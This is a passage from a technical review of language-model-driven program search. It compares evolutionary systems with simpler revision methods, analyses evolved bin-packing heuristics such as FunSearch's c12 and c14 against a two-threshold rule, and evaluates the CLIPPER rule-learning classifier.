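| ShinkaEvolve, as rebuilt by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1,402 |
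| Repeated short revisions | 54 | 1,560 |

In the last method, the model writes a program, sees its scores and error messages, and revises it. After at most six programs, it starts again from the task description. This method beat independent sampling by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. Starting later attempts from the best program so far, as an evolutionary search would, made no clear difference. In a related test, ShinkaEvolve trailed a revision method by 108 points even with twice as many tokens.

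Detailed feedback helped the model repair its programs. When a program failed some test cases, the next revision fixed all of them 52% of the time. This fell to 36% when the model saw only the number of valid cases and the total score. Final scores were also lower with this reduced feedback, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The more elaborate version of the revision method led independent sampling by only small, uncertain margins on a second benchmark and on ten newer contests. Xu and colleagues also used their own versions of the evolutionary systems. Still, these experiments support revision more than any other part of the evolutionary search, and revision needs neither a population nor an archive.

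### Stronger models and lighter systems

If models can do more of the work themselves, elaborate search systems may become less useful. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, tested this idea with two measures. The handcraftedness index describes how much structure people have built around the model:

- Index = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that decide which program the search uses next, K is the number of different kinds of request to the model, and Q is the average number of model calls in a run. For EoH, M = 2, K = 4 and Q = 828, which gives 8.9.

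The other measure, intelligence conversion efficiency, describes how much a system gains from a better model. Zhu and colleagues ran each system with ten models and plotted its performance against the models' results on four general benchmarks. The efficiency is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Performance is 1 divided by the gap, which is the average percentage by which the solutions fall short of a reference solution.

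Their own system, SimpleEvol, has a single line of programs. The model sees the latest results, a summary of earlier attempts and the best program so far, and writes another. It had the lowest index and the steepest slopes:

| System | Handcraftedness | Slope, route planning | Slope, vehicle deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
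| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

SimpleEvol also had the steepest slope on a third problem, scheduling jobs on a line of machines. With GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the reasoning models, SimpleEvol's average gap on routes with 50 stops was 4.8%, compared with 5.5% for FunSearch and 8.0% for ReEvo.

The pattern is suggestive, but for the same proportional improvement, the slope is steeper for a system that already writes better heuristics. The scale is 1 divided by the gap, so halving the gap from 10% to 5% gains 10 points, while halving it from 4% to 2% gains 25. The ranking also rests mainly on four systems, one of them designed by the people running the test.

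None of the four is independent sampling. SimpleEvol relies heavily on feedback. When Zhu and colleagues ran it with a small model and stopped showing it the best program so far, its gap rose from 10.0% to 14.6% on routes and from 3.1% to 11.5% on deliveries.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes an even smaller system, a script of about 400 lines that sends Claude Fable 5.1 the best program with a request for a full replacement. It ran overnight on a home computer, cost $27.72 and set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles into a square.

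But the starting program had beaten all ten old records before the model proposed anything. The search then raised the total score over 12 targets from 59.39 to 59.98, or 1%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5. The new records show that the old ones were easy to beat, but they provide little evidence about the value of evolutionary search, especially without a comparison with repeated sampling.

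### Searches that go in circles

A search that keeps changing its own programs can run out of new ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whatever its quality. The programs used a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid. The researchers also recorded each program's outline without details such as `LEFT` or `RIGHT`, to separate changes of structure from small substitutions.

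The experiment ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. The median chain visited only about 10 outlines in 300 steps. Random changes of the kind used in older genetic programming visited about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs.

The number of outlines depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 outlines, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number also varied by model. One run with Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with one outline throughout, while GPT-5 mini with reasoning switched on reached up to 225.

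When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced FunSearch's language model with random changes, the search produced plenty of variety but much worse results, so variety alone isn't enough. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection, which might push a real search out of these loops, and they used a small language that allows far fewer programs than Python. Their results are still a good reason to restart a search regularly or to count how many different structures it has tried.

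*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers 121 complete searches that used selection. Most edits adjusted numerical settings or made small local refinements. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. They included changing the overall design, making the code faster and adding an outside library.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In most evolutionary systems, the model learns how a program behaves only from the evaluator's feedback. *AgenticEvolve* gives each island an agent that can also write and run its own tests before submitting a candidate. The control version has the same archive, islands and agents, except that the agents can't run tests. Both versions submitted 90 candidates per run, and OpenEvolve had 180 attempts. Each method ran five times with each of three inexpensive 2026 models.

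On a standard set of bin-packing problems, the full system used 2.9 to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the model. The control and OpenEvolve both used 5.0 to 5.6% more, FunSearch's published rule 5.3%, and Best Fit 5.8%. The control and OpenEvolve did not differ significantly with any model, so the benefit came from the experiments rather than from having a long-running agent.

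One run shows how the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of Best Fit's wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated U(L), the space a bin with L units free would eventually waste. Its new rule puts an item of size s in the bin where it would most reduce expected waste, U(L) − U(L − s), and breaks ties with Best Fit. With this rule, the agent's first submission cut the excess on the hidden problems from 6.6% to 5.4%.

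The full system cost several times as much as the control, though no configuration averaged more than $4.50 per run. At equal cost, it still outperformed the control on bin packing with every model. On a factory scheduling task, the control was ahead at first, and the full system caught up only once its cost was about that of a complete control run or higher. On 12 tasks of recovering a hidden equation from data, the full system found the right structure for 11 at a total cost of $6.54, while the control found it for 6 at $12.12.

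These results are good evidence for letting the model experiment, but much weaker evidence about the evolutionary search, because both versions had archives and islands and neither was compared with a set of independent samples. SR-Scientist, a single agent that could also analyse the data, found the right structure for 6 of the 12 equations at about the same cost as the full system. Archives and islands may explain some of the gap between the two systems, but the systems also differ in other ways, and each ran only once per equation.

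### What a fair comparison holds equal

To measure what evolution adds, researchers need to hold these things equal:

- the language model and how long it may reason
- the task description, hints and starting program
- the kinds of program the evaluator accepts, and how long each may run
- the checks for programs that cheat
- the total budget
- the number of complete runs, the method of choosing a winner and the held-out data

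The budget should cover every call to the model, including calls that don't produce a program. Xu and colleagues tested one configuration of ShinkaEvolve in which such calls used a quarter of the tokens. Tokens are a good unit for the budget when all methods use the same model, but dollars are better when the models differ.

AgenticEvolve looks far more efficient when measured by formal evaluations than by dollars, because its own tests don't count as evaluations. The number of evaluations is the more useful measure when the evaluator takes hours per candidate, but for spam rules that can be scored in milliseconds, the dollar cost matters more.

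A fair comparison also requires equal effort in tuning each method. ShinkaEvolve wasn't competitive on the mathematical problems at its default settings, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted several of those settings before running the comparison.

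## What the evolved bin-packing heuristics do and where they fail

Researchers have studied evolved packing rules more closely than most other evolved programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch on cap sets and on online bin packing, the packing problem introduced earlier. Later systems such as EoH were also tested on online bin packing, which comes up in cutting materials and in scheduling jobs on computer clusters.

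### Choosing a bin

Suppose three bins already hold some items and have 60, 40 and 90 units of space left, in that order. An item of size 35 arrives. The three classic rules each make a different choice:

- First Fit uses the first bin with enough room, which has 60 left.
- Best Fit uses the tightest fit, the bin with 40 left.
- Worst Fit uses the bin with the most room, which has 90 left.

Best Fit, Worst Fit and First Fit all work as priority functions. Best Fit's `item - space` gives the bins priorities of −25, −5 and −55, so the item goes in the second bin. Worst Fit reverses the signs and uses an empty bin only if the item fits nowhere else. First Fit gives every bin the same priority, and the item goes in the earliest one.

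None of these rules uses any information about the items still to come. FunSearch's rules do so indirectly, because the search scored them on items from a known distribution. Here is how Best Fit and one of FunSearch's rules, which Herrmann and Pallez call c12, pack items of size 60, 75, 90 and 75 into bins of capacity 150:

| Item | Best Fit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | bin 1, leaving 90 | bin 1, leaving 90 |
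| 75 | bin 1, leaving 15 | bin 2, leaving 75 |
| 90 | bin 2, leaving 60 | bin 1, now full |
| 75 | bin 3, leaving 75 | bin 2, now full |

After two items, Best Fit has used one bin and c12 has used two. By the end, Best Fit has used three bins, while c12 still uses only two.

### c12: eleven branches, two thresholds

FunSearch evolved c12 for whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and bins of 150. The code is a chain of eleven if-then branches, and the priority depends only on the gap that the item would leave in the bin:

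| Gap left | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 there, so some bin always has a priority of at least 0.99. A bin where the gap would be 8 to 21 therefore never wins, and the differences between 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the branches can go. The rest amounts to this:

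```python
def priority(item, space):
    gap = space - item
    if gap <= 7:
        return 150 - gap    # tight fit: smallest gap first
    if gap <= 21:
        return 0            # never chosen
    return 1                # otherwise, the first such bin
```

This version differs slightly from c12. For example, c12 treats gaps of 4 and 5 as equal. In tests on 1,000 lists, the two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one bin.

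The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with a gap of 8 to 19 can never take another item, so 5 to 13% of its capacity is wasted. A gap of 20 or 21 is nearly as bad, since at most one item in 40 would fit. It is usually better to start a new bin and wait for items that fill both bins well, if enough items are still to come.

Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average for lists of 500 items, but more bins than Best Fit for lists of fewer than about 90. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had tested it on four standard sets of lists. The figures here are the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

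| Items per list | Best Fit | c12 | Rerun with a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 | 4.92 |
| 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 | 3.92 |

The search scored c12 only on lists of 120 items, not far above the break-even length, but c12's advantage kept growing on longer lists. The last column comes from *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants* (2025), in which Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues ran their own version of FunSearch with a small DeepSeek model. Their rule also beat Best Fit on all four sets, so the original result was not a fluke.

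### c14: a rule that depends on the neighbouring bin

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins of 100 and sizes from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often resembles real scheduling jobs. With the settings used here, the average item is about 40 and only 8.4% of items are smaller than 20. The code is just four lines long. For an item of size s, a bin with space b and a capacity of c, it works like this:

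1. Calculate f = (b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³ for every bin.
2. Change the sign of f for every bin that the item would not fill exactly.
3. From each bin's score, subtract the score of the bin before it in the list.

A reader can follow the first two steps. Only an exact fit keeps a positive score. For nearly all items, f shrinks as the space grows, so an empty bin scores highest among the rest. If the code stopped there, it would choose an exact fit when one existed and otherwise open a new bin.

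The third step makes the priority depend on the order of the bins. Take an item of size 40 and four bins with 45, 70, 70 and 100 units left:

| Order of the bins (space left) | Priorities | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, 70, 100 | −77, 51, 0, 19 | the first bin with 70 left |
| 70, 70, 45, 100 | −26, 0, −51, 71 | the empty bin |

Both rows have the same bins in a different order, but c14 opens a new bin only in the second. Nothing about packing explains why the order should matter. In the first row, the two bins with 70 units of space left are interchangeable, yet one scores 51 and the other 0.

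Herrmann and Pallez write that reading the code stopped helping at this step, so they turned to experiments, and they report only the ones that worked. A bin scores well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full, so they compared c14 with Worst Fit. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and checked where Worst Fit would have put each one. When both rules used a bin that already held something, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit would not have. In most of those cases, Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20, the hidden threshold mentioned earlier.

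They concluded that c14 roughly follows this rule: place the item where it fills a bin exactly, if possible; otherwise use the emptiest open bin if that leaves more than 20 units free; otherwise open a new bin. This is the same strategy as c12's, although they add that c14 departs from this summary noticeably often.

### The function from Evolution of Heuristics

The best rule that Liu and colleagues evolved with EoH, trained on the same five Weibull lists as c14, is easier to analyse because it ignores the other bins. With d for the gap b − s, and leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, it is:

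- Priority = b / ((eᵈ + 0.7) × eᵈ) + s√d / b + (0.5 if d > 3s)

The first term is large only for very tight fits. For an item of size 40, it is 23.5 when the gap is 0, 4.4 when the gap is 1, and less than 1 for larger gaps. The second term is highest when the gap equals the size of the item, which leaves room for exactly one more item of that size. An empty bin scores 3.10 for this item. An open bin scores higher only if placing the item there would leave a gap of 0, 1, or at least 27.

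This function also avoids awkward gaps, but its limit on the gap depends on the item's size. The limit is 13 for an item of size 30, while an item of size 50 goes into an open bin only if the gap would be 0 or 1. The last term matters only for items smaller than 25. A code comment calls it a penalty on large bins, but the term raises their priority.

Herrmann and Pallez consider this function less opaque than c14 but still hard to explain. That seems fair, since a reader can work out what it does with some algebra, but few would see the pattern by reading the code.

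### The two-threshold replacement

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared strategy into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b (which here is a threshold, not the space in a bin):

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, use the bin with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, consider the open bins where the gap would be at least b, and choose among them by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
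3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many pairs of numbers and compared the best with the evolved rules:

| Item sizes | Best version | Bins saved against the evolved rules | Bins saved against Best Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | First Fit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | Worst Fit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) | 3.39% |

The gains over c14 and EoH are tiny, so the main advantage is simplicity. The parameters a and b also have a clear meaning. In their 2025 workshop slides, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez suggest setting b just above the smallest item and a to about a third of it. For items from 20 to 100, this makes a roughly 7 and b roughly 21, almost exactly the limits hidden in c12.

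All their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) cite an estimate from the original work of $800 to $1,400 for a single FunSearch experiment. The comparison is a little unfair, because the laptop only had to tune a rule whose form was already known from studying FunSearch's output.

Having only two numbers also makes tuning easier. Sim and colleagues used a standard tool to retune c12's ten thresholds on five new lists from its own distribution. The retuned version did much worse than the original, probably because five lists were too few to set ten numbers well. On the lists of 1,000 items, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit.

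Like the evolved rules, the two-threshold rule is weak on short lists, because the list ends before the items that would have filled the half-empty bins arrive. On the Weibull items, however, it reaches its full advantage after far fewer items than c14 does.

The rule can perform worse when the item sizes don't suit it. Herrmann and Pallez say it can use up to c / (c − b) times the optimal number of bins, where c is the capacity. That limit would be 1.19 for the uniform settings, but the real worst case is higher. If every item has size 70, a second item would leave a gap of 10, so the rule puts each item in its own bin and uses twice as many bins as necessary. c12 does the same.

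### Away from the training distribution

All the tests of the evolved rules so far used new lists from the distributions the rules were trained on. The rules did well on these lists, so they had not simply memorised their training lists. They could still be overfitted to those distributions, and tests on data from the same distributions cannot detect that.

Sim and colleagues tested this on 6,064 problems from 12 existing collections, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. They compared five classic rules with five evolved ones: c12, c14, the EoH function, a second FunSearch rule trained on the same lists as c12, and a rule Liu and colleagues evolved without descriptions in words.

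Best Fit came first overall, with an excess of 5.85% across the whole suite, and had the lowest average excess on all but two of the collections. The excess for c14 was 113%, so it used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of bins. c14 came last on every collection, including one with Weibull sizes and bins of 100 but different distribution settings. The EoH function did not come first on any collection.

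The other two evolved rules each won one collection. The second FunSearch rule ranked near the bottom overall. The rule evolved without descriptions, which won the Weibull collection, came fourth overall, well ahead of the EoH function, although Liu and colleagues had found that the EoH function did better on their own Weibull tests.

The exception was c12, which came second overall and was close to Best Fit on most collections. The thresholds in its code are fixed numbers of units, so in a bin of 10,000 a gap between 8 and 21 is rare. In such bins, c12 is First Fit with a preference for very tight fits, which is a sensible general rule. It probably generalises well partly because the code that FunSearch tailored to its training items rarely takes effect on other collections.

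Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the other evolved rules, which changed the rules' average results over the whole suite by about 1% at most. The problem was therefore mainly the form of the rules, although the tuning used the original distributions and so was unlikely to help much with others.

Rules evolved with newer models can still do worse than Best Fit on distributions they weren't trained on. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) ran several search methods with GPT-5 mini, using five Weibull lists for training, and tested the resulting rules on five other types of distribution. With 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, the average excess was 1.9% for Best Fit, 4.8% for EoH's new rule and 3.8% for ReEvo's. The evolved rules did beat Best Fit on one of the five types, the lognormal.

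RAISE tries to fix this during the search. Every five generations, an ordinary optimiser, with no language model, looks for a slightly altered mix of item sizes on which the current best rule does badly, and adds a list of items with that mix to the evaluator. The final rule averaged an excess of 1.95% over 60 test sets, compared with about 2.10% for Best Fit and 3.60% for the same search without the added lists. The result depended on how far the optimiser could move from the training data. In the test with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, only two of the four settings for this distance beat Best Fit, one of them barely.

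The sturdier rule is also much harder to read. It is about 80 lines long and computes a weighted sum of a ranking, an estimate of how many future items would fit, a measure of tightness and several other terms. A few extra training lists might make the two-threshold rule similarly sturdy, but RAISE did not include it in the comparison.

Papers on new methods, including *EPOCH* (2026), still often test them on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. A better score on such items is weak evidence that a method finds good packing rules in general.

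### How much credit the search deserves

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing results don't amount to a mathematical discovery. In their view, the searches found effective variations on familiar strategies through trial and error, for problems nobody had studied because nobody thought they were important.

The last part is doubtful. *On the Sum-of-Squares Algorithm for Bin Packing* (Csirik, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) analyses a rule from 1999 that works for any fixed mix of whole-number sizes. That covers FunSearch's uniform case and, with a little rounding, the Weibull one. For each possible placement of a new item, the rule counts the open bins filled to each level and adds up the squares of those counts. It chooses the placement with the smallest sum, which keeps a wide variety of gaps available. The paper proves that if the share of space wasted by the best possible packing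 shrinks to zero as the list grows, the share wasted by this rule does too.

FunSearch's priority functions receive the whole list of bins, so they could have used the same idea. None of the bin-packing studies described here ran the Sum-of-Squares rule, so it is unclear whether the evolved rules improve on the best earlier methods or only on the simplest ones.

The two sides are partly arguing over different claims about interpretability. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs are easier to understand than a list of numbers, which is true even of c14. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether a reader could have foreseen the gain over Best Fit, which is a harder test. By their account, c12's performance was fairly easy to interpret, but c14 and the EoH function fail the test.

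They also concede that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them find their own rule, since learning that a better solution exists is often a large part of the difficulty in research. They also accept that their study resembles the process FunSearch's creators had in mind, in which the search produces a program and researchers examine it for useful features.

The second concession matters more than Herrmann and Pallez allow. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main strategy in 2023, which is to use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space. Herrmann and Pallez made it precise, worked out when it helps and reduced it to two numbers. The search contributed a useful idea, at least for these items, but people had to extract it. The simple rule they then wrote is a better choice than any of the evolved programs it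 came from.

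## Complete classifiers written as rules and functions

A language model writing a classifier may have only a few hundred labelled examples in which to find a pattern, whereas researchers can generate as many bin-packing lists as they need. The model can write the whole classifier at once or build up a rule set, which is a classifier that adds up the votes of several if-then rules.

Kumar and colleagues' CLIPPER builds a rule set one rule at a time. It takes its outer loop from SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that uses no language model. (William Cohen co-wrote both.) SLIPPER searches through combinations of simple tests, such as whether a person is at least 30 or a message contains the word "free". CLIPPER replaces that search with a request to a language model and leaves the rest almost unchanged, which makes the two easy to compare.

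Both systems use boosting, which combines many rough rules into a more accurate classifier. After each rule, boosting gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules classify poorly, so the next rule is fitted mainly to those.

### One round of CLIPPER

CLIPPER handles two classes at a time and treats the rarer one as positive. Every rule votes for the positive class. Every example also gets a default score, which starts out negative. Each round has five steps:

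1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 training examples at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. The language model receives these examples with their labels and weights, and writes one Python function that returns `True` for a group of mostly positive examples. The prompt asks for a single list of conditions joined by `and`.
3. CLIPPER runs the function on all the training examples, including those the model never saw.
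4. If the function does well enough, CLIPPER adds it to the rule set. Otherwise it discards the function and adjusts the default score.
5. CLIPPER updates the example weights.

The weights D(i) always add up to 1. With n training examples, and with yᵢ equal to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the formulas are:

- Positive coverage: p = the sum of D(i) over the positive examples that the rule covers
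- Negative coverage: q = the sum of D(i) over the negative examples that the rule covers
- Rule weight: α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε = 1 / (2n)
- New weight of a covered example: D(i) × exp(−yᵢα) / Z

The weights of examples that the rule doesn't cover change only through division by Z, which makes all the weights sum to 1 again. The small number ε keeps the rule weight finite when a rule covers no negative examples.

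Suppose that n = 100 and a rule has p = 0.30 and q = 0.05. Then ε = 0.005, and the rule weight is ½ ln(0.305 / 0.055), or about 0.86. The update multiplies the weight of each covered positive example by 0.42 and that of each covered negative example by 2.35:

| Examples | Weight before | After multiplying | After dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, covered | 0.30 | 0.127 | 0.142 |
| Negative, covered | 0.05 | 0.118 | 0.132 |
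| Not covered | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.726 |

The covered positives and negatives now have almost the same weight, so adding the same rule again would help very little. The uncovered examples have gained weight, and more of them will appear in the next prompt.

CLIPPER keeps a rule only if √p − √q, which is 0.32 here, exceeds the difference between √P and √Q, where P and Q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples. In the first round the two classes weigh about the same, so √P and √Q are nearly equal and the rule passes. After the update, P is 0.37 and Q is 0.63, so the next rule needs a √p − √q above 0.19.

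To classify a new example, CLIPPER adds the default score to the weights of the rules that match, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. If 24% of the training examples are positive, the default score starts at about −0.57. One match with the rule above brings the total to 0.29. To check a prediction, a person only has to look at the default score and the rules that matched.

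In one version of CLIPPER, the model can also test a few conditions on the full training data before it submits a rule. Here are its tests from the first round of a run on census data, where the positive class is people who earn more than $50,000:

| Condition | p | q | √p − √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, with at least a bachelor's degree | 0.158 | 0.026 | 0.23 |
| The same, and works at least 40 hours a week | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
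| Capital gain above $7,000 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Married, degree, 40 hours, and aged at least 30 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

The model submitted the last of these and CLIPPER kept it, although the capital-gain test had a higher score. After two rules were in place, the model proposed married managers who work at least 40 hours a week. That rule covered a positive weight of 0.055 and a negative weight of 0.022. This was not enough, so CLIPPER rejected it.

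### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight datasets from earlier research on interpretable models. The tasks include predicting who will reoffend, repay a loan, have a stroke or cancel a phone contract. Each method learned from ten random training subsets ("seeds") at each training size. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is fast and cheap. The researchers chose the prompts and settings using ten other datasets, so tuning did not inflate the test results. The averages below exclude the college attendance dataset, which is too small for the larger training sizes.

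When both systems saw only 100 examples per round, CLIPPER had a lower average error than SLIPPER at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%.

But SLIPPER doesn't need to limit itself to 100 examples, because an ordinary search can go through the whole training set. Giving CLIPPER longer prompts did not close this gap. On the development datasets, going from 100 to 400 examples per prompt raised the error slightly, and the model made counting mistakes on long samples. Hints worked better. These list the best single test for each column, which SLIPPER's search finds using all the data. The table shows average test error in per cent:

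| Training examples | SLIPPER, all data | CLIPPER | CLIPPER with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| 250 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 600 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| 1,200 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

Without hints, CLIPPER outperforms full-data SLIPPER up to about 500 training examples. With hints, it outperforms SLIPPER at every size except the largest, 2,000.

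These differences are small. Always predicting the more common class would give an average error of about 28%, and on some datasets no method does much better than this baseline. On the stroke data, every system in the table has an error of roughly 4.9%, which is what always predicting "no stroke" would give.

Some older methods also perform just as well. Boosted stumps, which combine 15 rules of one condition each, had an average error of 21.7% with 1,200 examples, the same as CLIPPER with hints. Kumar and colleagues leave boosted stumps out of their main comparison with rule learners because they class them as an ensemble, but 15 one-condition rules are easy to read. For tables with meaningful columns, then, the language model's advantage over older methods that need little computation is mostly limited to small training sets, and it is modest even there.

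The rule sets are usually short enough to inspect. The median CLIPPER rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the training size. Hints made the rule sets longer. With 2,000 training examples, the median was 10 rules with hints, compared with 7 for both full-data SLIPPER and CLIPPER without hints. One version produced rule sets of 1 to 74 rules at that training size. Each rule can also contain several conditions.

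### Text and extracted values

CLIPPER's lead is much larger on text. Kumar and colleagues used two collections of spam and three of product, film and restaurant reviews. CLIPPER read the raw text and could use regular expressions, while SLIPPER could test only whether a word was present. The strongest of the other older methods was a decision tree learner. Average errors in per cent were:

| Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | Decision tree |
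|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| 750 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER had an error rate of 2.0% on text messages with 750 examples, compared with 13.4% for never predicting spam. The tree learner did better than CLIPPER on YouTube spam, with an error rate of 6.6% against 8.3%.

Regular expressions explain only a little of CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER. When CLIPPER could test only for words, as SLIPPER does, its average error with 750 examples was 16.4%, still almost ten points below SLIPPER's. A language model has already learned that "refund" and "disappointed" suggest a bad review, while SLIPPER has to learn this about each word separately from a few hundred examples.

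The model may also have seen these public datasets during training. To check, Kumar and colleagues tested on abstracts of economics papers whose labels first appeared in 2025, after the model's training data ended. CLIPPER still had the lowest error when it read raw text, 6.9% compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER, but the difference is about four abstracts out of 285. When restricted to words, CLIPPER had an error of 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER. So CLIPPER's large lead on the older datasets may be partly due to the model having seen them in training.

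CLIPPER was not the most accurate method on every text task. One task was to predict from a patient's notes which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need. With about 3,300 training notes, CLIPPER was correct 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%.

A rule can also return a value instead of a vote. Kumar and colleagues asked for rules that pull ten kinds of information out of patient notes, such as age, weight and sodium level. Here p is the weight of the examples for which the rule returns the right value, and q is the weight of those for which it returns a wrong one. A rule that finds nothing abstains. If several rules return different values, the value with the largest total rule weight wins.

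They compared regular expressions with Python functions, which can also do arithmetic. One Python rule, for example, turns "233 k/μL" into a platelet count of 233,000. The standard of comparison was a set of regular expressions that the researchers had written with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. In the table, precision is the share of returned values that are right, recall is the share of requested values that the rules find, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low:

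| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, regular expressions | 96.3 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| CLIPPER, Python | 96.1 | 91.4 | 93.7 |
| Written with Fable 5.1 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

The Python rules are more accurate but take longer to read. The rules for one kind of information typically take up about 80 lines of code, so the rules for all ten kinds would take up around 800.

### What makes CLIPPER work

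Kumar and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. In one test, they asked the model for a complete classifier in a single function. In another, they kept the one-rule-at-a-time approach but replaced boosting with set covering, an older method that simply removes the examples each new rule covers. The figures are average errors in per cent on seven datasets:

| Training examples | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
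|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time, boosting | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| One rule at a time, set covering | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Whole classifier at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |

Boosting and set covering perform about equally well, which suggests that the benefit comes from writing the rules one after another. But the single-request version also made far fewer calls to the model, and it had only the default to fall back on if its one function failed the acceptance test. A fairer comparison would sample ten complete classifiers and keep the best.

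Switching among six language models made little difference. With 250 training examples and three seeds, the average error ranged from 23.3% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 24.8% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download.

The model mattered much more when it worked as a general coding agent. Kumar and colleagues gave several agents all 250 examples and let them run their own code, then asked for a readable classifier:

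| Model | Error in CLIPPER | Error as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.8 | 24.0 |

CLIPPER's fixed procedure helps the weaker models a lot but the stronger ones hardly at all. The best coding agents, running OpenAI's Sol and Claude Opus 5, reached 22.9% and 23.0%. CLIPPER's main advantage over the strong agents is its lower cost. A CLIPPER run with Flash-Lite cost about $0.04, while runs with four of the stronger agents cost between $0.39 and $1.02.

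The figure for Sol comes from a repeat of the experiment. In the original, Sol installed standard machine-learning software in 10 of its 24 runs, including the one in which it copied out a decision tree as if-then rules. After Kumar and colleagues explicitly banned installing such software, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The ban made sense because the experiment was meant to test whether language models can write rules themselves, but someone who just wants accurate, readable rules has no reason to impose it. Sol's 20.7% error with 250 examples is lower than any error in the earlier table, including those with 2,000 examples. However, nearly all the gain came from two datasets, and three other agents that used the same software did worse than the best rival system in those runs.

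The clearest evidence about why CLIPPER works comes from a test in which Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes, such as "a05" for the column "education", but left the numbers in the table unchanged. With 250 examples, CLIPPER's average error over all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use names, has an error of about 23% on the same data, whether or not it is trained on all the examples. So without meaningful names, CLIPPER loses its advantage and does slightly worse than SLIPPER. Removing the names raised CLIPPER's error by 3.3 points on the drinking-water data but lowered it by 2.2 points on the college data, where the model's assumptions may have been misleading.

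### RuleChef and revising a whole rule set

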